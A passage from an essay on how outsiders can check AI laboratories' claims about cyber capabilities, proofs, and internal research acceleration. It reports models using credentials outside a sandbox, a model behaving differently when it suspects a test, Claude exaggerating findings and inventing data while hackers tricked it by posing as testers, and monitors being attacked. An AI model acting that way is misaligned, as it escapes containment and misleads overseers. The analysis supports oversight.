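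The patched flaws showed that the model could find serious bugs, but there was much less evidence for the claim about "thousands". Outside contractors had checked 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings were similar, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical flaws on its list. But the company had sent the findings that looked most severe to reviewers first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

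In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results for 1,752 suspected software flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 of them (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overstated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws. By then Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

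flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* had already complained about how little Anthropic showed at the launch, pointing out that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card contained no count of zero-days and no list of confirmed flaws. That criticism of the system card is fair, although the post by Carlini and colleagues supplied some of what was missing. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* accepted that restricting access was in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged.

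### Committing to a secret

Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims would be hard for outsiders to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published 15 cryptographic commitments to flaws and attacks that they were not yet willing to describe.

A commitment uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Anthropic used a function called SHA-3-224, whose output is 56 characters long. The procedure, known as commit-and-reveal, works like this:

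1. The laboratory writes a report, *d*, and computes its hash, *H(d)*.
2. It publishes *H(d)* and keeps *d* private.
3. It tells the software's developers about the flaw and gives them time to fix it.
4. It publishes *d*.
5. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and compare it with the one from step 2.

If the two hashes match, the laboratory had that exact document when it published the hash. The method depends on two properties of the hash function. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the report, so publishing the hash does not help attackers. The laboratory also cannot feasibly prepare two different reports with the same hash and choose between them later, because that would take around 2¹¹² attempts. Anyone could discover a secret that was just "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and seeing which one matched. A long technical report avoids this problem, and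 so does a short message with random characters added.

Robert Hooke used this idea in 1676, when he published an anagram of his law of springs. He revealed the solution two years later to show that he had already known the law.

Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal the contents of each commitment within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In mid-July, Anthropic still listed all 15 commitments only as hashes, which was within the deadline for any flaw it had reported after early March.

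Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the hidden files behind the hashes could be empty. Once Anthropic publishes a file, readers can test whether the flaw it describes is real, but a matching hash doesn't show whether the model found the flaw alone or how many times it had failed before.

Selective opening is a subtler problem. A forecaster could commit to two predictions, that a share price will rise and that it will fall, and later open only the correct one. The hash would match, and the forecaster would look skilled. This works less well for software flaws, because each report must describe a real bug, but a laboratory could still commit only to its successes.

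Anthropic partly addressed this in May by starting a public ledger of commitments. It never removes a hash, so everyone can see which ones remain unopened. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers the project's name, the flaw's location and severity, the steps to reproduce it and other details. Once the disclosure period ends, readers can download the document and check it.

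The ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it leaves out most of the model's suggestions, including ones that reviewers rejected. The commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so the day the hash first appeared in public is safer to rely on. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, nobody else learns why. The finding may have been a false alarm or a known bug, or someone may have edited the report, which gives it a new hash and a new entry. The number of withdrawals therefore isn't a count of the model's mistakes.

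### What others have confirmed since April

On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) published the following totals for its search of open-source software. They include findings by Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models.

| Stage | Findings | Who vouches for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
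| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms for 1,862; nobody outside Anthropic for 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers replied, but did not necessarily agree |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers changed their software |

The patches are the best evidence in the table, because volunteers with no stake in Anthropic thought the bugs were worth fixing. But patches arrive slowly, so 629 is a poor estimate of how many real flaws the models found.

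Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive rate" covers only the findings that the firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may never fix. The company also reports that Claude and the firms agreed on severity in 88% of 1,868 cases. But the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, and they rated most of the other 132 findings high.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been the project's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 fixed flaws, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals in the ledger, and thought this looked like "a staggering failure". But Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patches on the same date, and most of the difference is probably fixes whose details are still hidden in the ledger. The ledger labels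 a finding a duplicate when two of Anthropic's own findings turn out to be the same bug, but Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

Garrity's search of public records is more useful than his reading of the ledger. He found 442 entries attributable to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of security flaws. These entries confirm, without relying on Anthropic's totals, that the models and researchers found hundreds of real flaws. Attackers had used only two of the 442, which could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant or that developers fixed them in time.

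His criticism of how Anthropic ran the ledger also holds up better. Commit-and-reveal is of little use if the laboratory doesn't reveal its findings on time, and in June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* identified ten undisclosed findings that were already past the company's 90-day limit. The ledger also omitted the one CVE that he had found in the original announcement, which Anthropic's dashboard now lists. In several cases the patch predated Anthropic's report, so someone else may have found the flaw first. According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Anthropic did not update the ledger from its launch on 22 May until about the start of September.

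The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that far fewer than 94.2% of the reports he assessed described vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg had received 45 reports and assessed 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. This does not contradict Anthropic's rate, because Anthropic had by then begun sending many maintainers reports that no outside firm had checked. A maintainer may also decide that a real bug is not a security flaw. But a maintainer who relied on the 94.2% figure could spend a lot of unpaid time on reports that turn out not to be useful.

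The largest totals are the hardest to check. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figure came from a survey of 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The partners may well be right about their own software, but outsiders can't inspect most of the flaws or see how the 33 organisations differ from those that did not answer.

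### Tests by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had access to Mythos Preview and ran its own experiments. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model could complete any task before April 2025.

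These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

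AISI's results made it much harder to dismiss the model's abilities as marketing. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Even if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck almost one time in five.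 But its three completions of Cooling Tower prove that it could do that task.

Other researchers cannot repeat these tests without the same access. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give Mythos Preview as an example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment and let outsiders test the model, but independent scientists still could not reproduce the evidence behind its safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, so other releases presumably give scientists even less to work with.

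### Proofs that a computer can check

Outsiders can check mathematical results more completely. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author first states the theorem in Lean using exact definitions, such as that an even number equals 2*a* for some whole number *a*. The author then writes a proof that two even numbers, 2*a* and 2*b*, add up to 2(*a* + *b*), which is also even. Lean breaks this proof down into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems that Lean has already checked. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Authors can leave a gap in a proof by writing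 "sorry", but Lean keeps track of every theorem that depends on such a gap.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor, a student or a secret model wrote it. The theorem would be just as certain if OpenAI withheld everything about its model.

People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the English version. Suppose an author accidentally writes a theorem about every number that is both even and odd. Lean will accept a proof that all such numbers are greater than a million, because no such numbers exist. Lean's main mathematical library also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a careless author can write a statement that doesn't mean what they intended. An expert can usually check a statement much faster than a long proof. For manuscripts without a Lean proof, mathematicians have to check the argument as well. OpenAI acknowledged that these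 manuscripts could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

Checking the proof in Lean cannot confirm that the model worked unaided. A person might have chosen a promising problem, suggested a method or picked the best of a thousand attempts, and the finished proof would look the same. To find out, outsiders would need the instructions the model received, the full record of its attempts and the number of problems on which it failed. They could also give the model new problems and watch it work, which would require access to the model but not knowledge of how OpenAI trained it.

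Lean also cannot establish that an idea is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This literature search was useful, but it wasn't what Weil had claimed. Lean would have accepted correct versions of those published proofs too.

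### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Biologists had a similar dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

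Other biologists can test what the enzymes do by making them and running the reactions, but the results would not show whether the important idea came from Claude or from the scientists in Copenhagen. The phrase "helped discover" is vague enough to fit both accounts. To find out how much Claude contributed, someone would have to compare the group's dated notes with its complete conversations with the model and see what Claude added that the scientists had not already told it. Commit-and-reveal could help in future cases. If scientists published a hash of their notes before consulting a model, they could later prove what they had already written without revealing their ideas in the meantime.

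### The espionage report

Anthropic offered much less checkable evidence in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the report on AI-assisted hacking that alarmed a senator and that LeCun scorned. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign and that people had stepped in for only a few important decisions.

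The report described the stages of the attack and how the hackers had tricked Claude by posing as legitimate security testers. It also disclosed that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, which made the attack less impressive. But it named no victims and gave no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other companies use to look for the same intruders on their own networks.

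Security researcher Kevin Beaumont quickly criticised the complete lack of indicators of compromise in Anthropic's report and thought existing defences would probably detect the tools involved. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. His doubt is less convincing now that AISI has watched a model take over a simulated network, but that result doesn't show that Anthropic described the 2025 campaign accurately.

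Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so they could have checked parts of the story privately. It also corrected its public account. Anthropic had first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original wording greatly overstated the speed of the attack, one of the most striking claims in the announcement, and outsiders had no records they could have used to work out the right number.

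The company had some good reasons to withhold details. Victims may not want publicity, and attackers who see their addresses published know which ones to abandon. It could still have published a few indicators after the investigation, or asked one victim or government agency to confirm the main facts publicly under its own name. Even then, the estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work would have been hard to interpret. If Claude sent 900 routine commands and a person made the 100 decisions that determined whether the attack worked, Claude did 90% of the work when every action counts equally, but much less when actions are weighted by their effect on the outcome.

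### Existence, rates, causes and absence

The patched flaw in OpenBSD is enough to show that Mythos Preview can find an old bug in well-tested software, provided that the model really did the work. In the same way, a demonstration can confirm a warning, and one valid proof is enough to establish a theorem. For such claims, it hardly matters how much else the laboratory keeps secret.

Calculating a success rate also requires counting the failures. Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD about a thousand times for a total of just under $20,000, and also found several dozen other bugs. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they warned that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If a laboratory published only the $50 run, readers would greatly underestimate the cost of finding such a flaw, even if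 the report were accurate.

To establish a cause, researchers have to compare cases that differ in only one important way. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The better model probably explains much of the increase, but Mozilla's engineers may also have searched longer or learned how to use these tools. Anthropic ran a closer comparison by giving both models the same known Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the models might have done worse against a real browser, but it is good evidence that the better model caused the higher success rate. Outsiders need access to both models to repeat the test. They face the same difficulty with claims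 that AI is speeding up AI research, because the comparison depends on a company's internal records.

Even a long run of good test results cannot prove that a model is safe, but it can put an upper limit on the estimated risk. If a model behaves safely in all of *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 still used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, a big improvement on 39% for Mythos 5.

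If Mythos 5.2 had instead scored zero, its true escape rate in similar scenarios could still have been as high as one in 600, or nearly 1,700 escapes in a million such tasks. Real tasks may also differ from the tests in ways that affect the model's behavior. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and a model that behaves well because it treats the situation as a test may behave differently when it doesn't.

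## Claims that rest on a laboratory's own internal measurements

Outsiders can check a software flaw or a proof without knowing how a model produced it, but they have nothing similar to examine when a laboratory reports how much of its research its models do, or how much faster that research is going. The laboratory decides what to count, holds the records and announces the result. Premise 2 of the argument, that the evidence supports the claim, is weakest here, because readers can misinterpret even an accurate number.

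The most important claim of this kind is that AI is speeding up AI research. If a model helps build a better model, which then helps even more, progress could become very fast. At the end point, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI counted

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted the lines that reached production and that its software could attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes some that other programs generated. An outsider would need the codebase and the attribution software to repeat the count,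 and the count would still not show whether the lines were useful.

The article also claims that engineers merge eight times as much code as before. The baseline is 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 alone in another. Output per engineer was already rising in 2025, so the two baselines should give somewhat different ratios. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

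For harder questions, Anthropic used Claude as the judge. It reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by a Claude model. In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%, a difference of about 17 cases.

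Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge did not simply prefer the machine's answer. The result also shows how much the 64% depends on which moments Anthropic picked. An outsider would need the session records and some human judges to repeat either test.

Anthropic could easily let outsiders run one of its tests. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training. But if Anthropic published the code and the correctness checks,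 anyone could run the test on models that are on sale.

In September, Anthropic published a broader estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which found that Claude "led" an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings.

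A model might rate AI work too generously, but a constant bias would not easily explain the rise, because it would have inflated February's figure as well. Where the model draws the line between "leads" and the level just below it matters more. AI collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, so at least 64% was at that lower level. If human raters moved a quarter of that work up to "leads", the index would rise from 26% to 42%. If they instead moved half of the "leads" work down, it would fall to 13%.

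To repeat the whole exercise, an outsider would need the records, Anthropic's instructions to the rating model, and the rule for weighing a two-hour task against a two-month one. A smaller check might be enough. A reviewer could draw 200 tasks at random and ask people outside the company to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If they also put 26% at "leads", the sampling error would be about six percentage points either way. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Without a standard method, another laboratory could report the same 26% and have measured something quite different.

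On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs such help can be very useful, but readers may expect something called "automated" to need less. To check the claim, an outsider would need the full list of tasks (including failures), OpenAI's standard for success, and a record of each human intervention.

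### Evidence of a smaller change

Within a week of publishing the 26% figure, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which it reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Yet the company had also reported that Claude's share of the work rose at least 26-fold in six months.

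In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's published results on real research tasks as flat. Anyone can check his reading against the same charts, but published charts may leave out a laboratory's newest models.

Kirgis and colleagues ran their own test instead, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, since agents that succeed 60% of the time would fail twice in a row about one time in six. But the design is good, because the agents could not have memorised the answers, and the judges knew the subject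 and did not have to rely on a company's ratings.

These failures also fit Anthropic's description of its own models. The company wrote that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

### Why a large share of the work can mean a small change in pace

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that AI helps with, and let *s* be how many times faster that part becomes. Then

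pace = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose programming took 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team would then work 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast, because it would still spend as long as before choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and arguing about the results. Anthropic has run into this problem, as its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

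In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much as they would without AI. By October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the October answers, which came from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they would not imply that the company was moving 12 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, only doubles the overall pace.

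Some of the extra work also would not have happened without Claude. Anthropic gives an example from April, when Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the errors a thousand times rarer, but they did not speed up the development of the next model by four years.

A modest speed-up now is not very reassuring. If AI gave the same 12-fold gain on 90% of the work instead of 55%, research would move almost six times as fast as it did without AI. The share of work that AI does is therefore worth tracking as an early sign of what may happen when it takes over the remaining slow steps. The formula leaves out the possibility that discoveries become harder to make, in which case AI might have to do more of the research just to keep progress from slowing.

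### An outside estimate of the pace

METR based its estimate that the pace had doubled partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the true acceleration might be nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies on models the public has never used. Besides Model 2, which finished training in July, METR had scores for two newer models, Model 3 and Model 4. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher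 because it included newer unreleased models. Two careful people can therefore reach different conclusions because one has seen three more data points. METR's estimate does not refute Naam, who was looking at OpenAI.

METR named two reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, on which models may be improving faster than on the rest of research. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. But if a normal rise would have been 13 points, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. METR also thought its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

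The cause is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI, although headlines make the gap between the two estimates look wider.

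Readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

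His is a fair reason to hide research methods from rivals, but the secrecy leaves the public with stronger evidence for the steeper slope than for the claim that AI caused most of it. An outside organisation has seen the data behind the slope and published the slope with its margin of error. For AI's role, the public has METR's judgement and some fragments of the evidence.

### From a test score to an assurance

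Laboratories also use internal measurements to argue that a model is safe. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that companies published test results and announced reassuring conclusions without explaining how the results supported them.

One of his examples was OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached the company's "high" threshold for biological danger, and reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. A reader who saw only these scores would probably guess that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right, because making a weapon takes practical skills that written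 questions don't test. But OpenAI needed to make that argument and say what result would have changed its conclusion.

In its 2026 reports, Anthropic partly answers this criticism by explaining at length how its evidence supports its conclusions and by defining a threshold at which it must have stronger protections in place. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. That claim is precise enough that it could be false, which makes it an improvement on the o3 report.

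Anthropic's August report may have been wrong. METR compared it with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In Anthropic's defence, part of METR's evidence did not exist when the August report came out, because Model 4 finished training only afterwards and Model 3 probably did too. The low end of METR's range, 1.3, would also leave Anthropic well short of the threshold.

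Anthropic has dealt with much of the complaint about missing explanations, but less of the complaint that the evidence does not support the conclusion. The second complaint is becoming harder to resolve because models now score near the maximum on SWE-bench, a standard programming test, and CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce published research. If a model fails a test of research ability, that is some evidence that it can't replace researchers. Once it passes, the company has to find a harder test or rely on staff surveys and judgement, as Anthropic did in February.

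The monitoring figures that Anthropic published in September have a different weakness. They measure how active the monitors were, but not how many harmful actions got past them. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic would see a low rate of blocked actions if its agents behaved well, but also if the monitor was poor at spotting bad behaviour.

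Someone could tell these possibilities apart by planting actions that the monitor should catch and counting how many it missed. METR has done something close to this, and its work gave readers information about the monitors that a billion screened decisions could not. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

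### Would reports on internal models make these claims checkable?

Charnock and colleagues list 15 things that laboratories should report about the models they use for their own research, testing, training data and infrastructure, whether or not customers can buy those models. A laboratory would report whenever its use of these models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, while regulators and outside evaluators would get the sensitive details in confidence. In the table, "reviewers" means people with that confidential access.

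| What the laboratory would report | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | |
| How internal models are related to public ones | Reviewers could, from training records |
| Scores on public tests relevant to automating AI research | Yes. Reviewers could rerun the tests, and so could the public once the model is on sale |
| Share of internal computing that runs these models | Reviewers could, from usage logs, but the share does not show how much research speeds up |
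| Where internal models are far more capable than public ones | Only if the laboratory gives scores, because a broad description is hard to refute |
| **Usage** | |
| Kinds of tasks the models do | Reviewers could, but "coding" or "research assistance" tells readers little |
| How long models work without human steering | Reviewers could, once the laboratory defines steering |
| Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how | Reviewers could count them, and could plant errors to see whether the experts notice |
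| **Safeguards** | |
| Which safeguards are in place | Reviewers could, if they also confirm that the safeguards are switched on |
| How the laboratory has tried to defeat them | Yes. Reviewers could repeat the attacks and try others |
| Scores on tests for misalignment and ease of monitoring | Reviewers could rerun them, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| **Governance** | |
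| Prohibited uses | Anyone could read the rules, but only logs show whether people follow them |
| Staff policies and channels for reporting incidents | Employees could confirm whether they work |
| Which behaviours the laboratory monitors and how it would respond | Partly. Outsiders could compare the plan with its response to a disclosed incident |
| How often it reviews its practices | Reviewers could, from dated documents |
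| Who has access to the models | Reviewers could, from access records |

The test scores would do most to settle the argument about pace. METR and readers of public charts disagree largely because METR has seen results from unreleased models. If every laboratory published dated scores for its best internal model each quarter, anyone could plot them and debate the trend. But Charnock and colleagues suggest using RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and they admit that the most capable models may soon saturate both tests. Laboratories would need to keep adding harder tests and run old and new ones side by side for a while, so that switching tests did not distort the trend.

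The list by Charnock and colleagues includes no item on how much of the research AI does or how much faster it has made the laboratory. This is not a flaw, because they wanted to find out whether internal use is safe. But a company could follow the whole proposal and still publish an automation figure that nobody could reproduce.

They suggest that companies begin with four items that have large benefits and impose little burden: the behaviours they monitor and their planned responses, the capability gap with public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. The first three are descriptions, which a company can make accurate but uninformative. Only the share of reviewed changes is a number that someone else could recount.

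Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check its report. They think companies have little incentive to do so, because California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and regulators could later hold a misleading statement against them. That seems optimistic, because a written record deters a company only if someone eventually sees the evidence that contradicts it. For Anthropic's August report, this took 11 weeks of unusual access. Charnock and colleagues also note that a company that must publish what it finds may choose not to look very hard.

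A laboratory could make its automation figures more credible to outsiders with little extra work by fixing its counting rules before each quarter and publishing them, or only their hash if the rules were sensitive. This would prevent it from adjusting the definition of "leads" after seeing the result. It could also let a reviewer choose the sample. Anthropic reported that safety work received 6% of its AI research computing during one week in July, and 12% of the part used for research that AI carried out. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, it counted computing that served safety and capability equally as capability work, which makes the figures conservative. But Anthropic chose the week, and a reviewer could check whether it was typical by picking another at random.

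## Confidential access for outside evaluators, and who controls their reports

A reviewer who picks a random week from Anthropic's computing records needs access that the public does not have. In controlled disclosure, a laboratory shows its evidence to selected reviewers, who promise to keep it confidential, and the reviewers publish their conclusions. If the reviewers can finish before a decision is due, premise 5 of the argument fails, because outsiders will have something better to rely on than the laboratory's word.

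Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents confidential access as a way to be accountable while keeping dangerous and commercially sensitive information secret. Evaluators can read the material that the company withholds from the public and publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Outsiders still have to trust somebody. They now depend on the reviewer, much as Hardwig's layperson depends on an expert. A reviewer deserves that trust only with:

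- access to evidence that could overturn the laboratory's claim, as well as the evidence that supports it
- enough competence to notice what is missing or badly measured
- independence from the laboratory
- freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion and to say what the laboratory removed.

Readers may not notice when one of these is missing, because a reviewer who saw everything and found no problem could write much the same report as one who saw very little.

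In the past, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that the danger often depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the break-in supports the argument.

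On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of the questions an independent investigation of a misbehaving model should answer and the access it might need. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. Ideally, they would also see how the behaviour changed when developers removed parts of the training data. METR's staff arrived at OpenAI the next day and were given much less access than this.

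### A proposal for auditing

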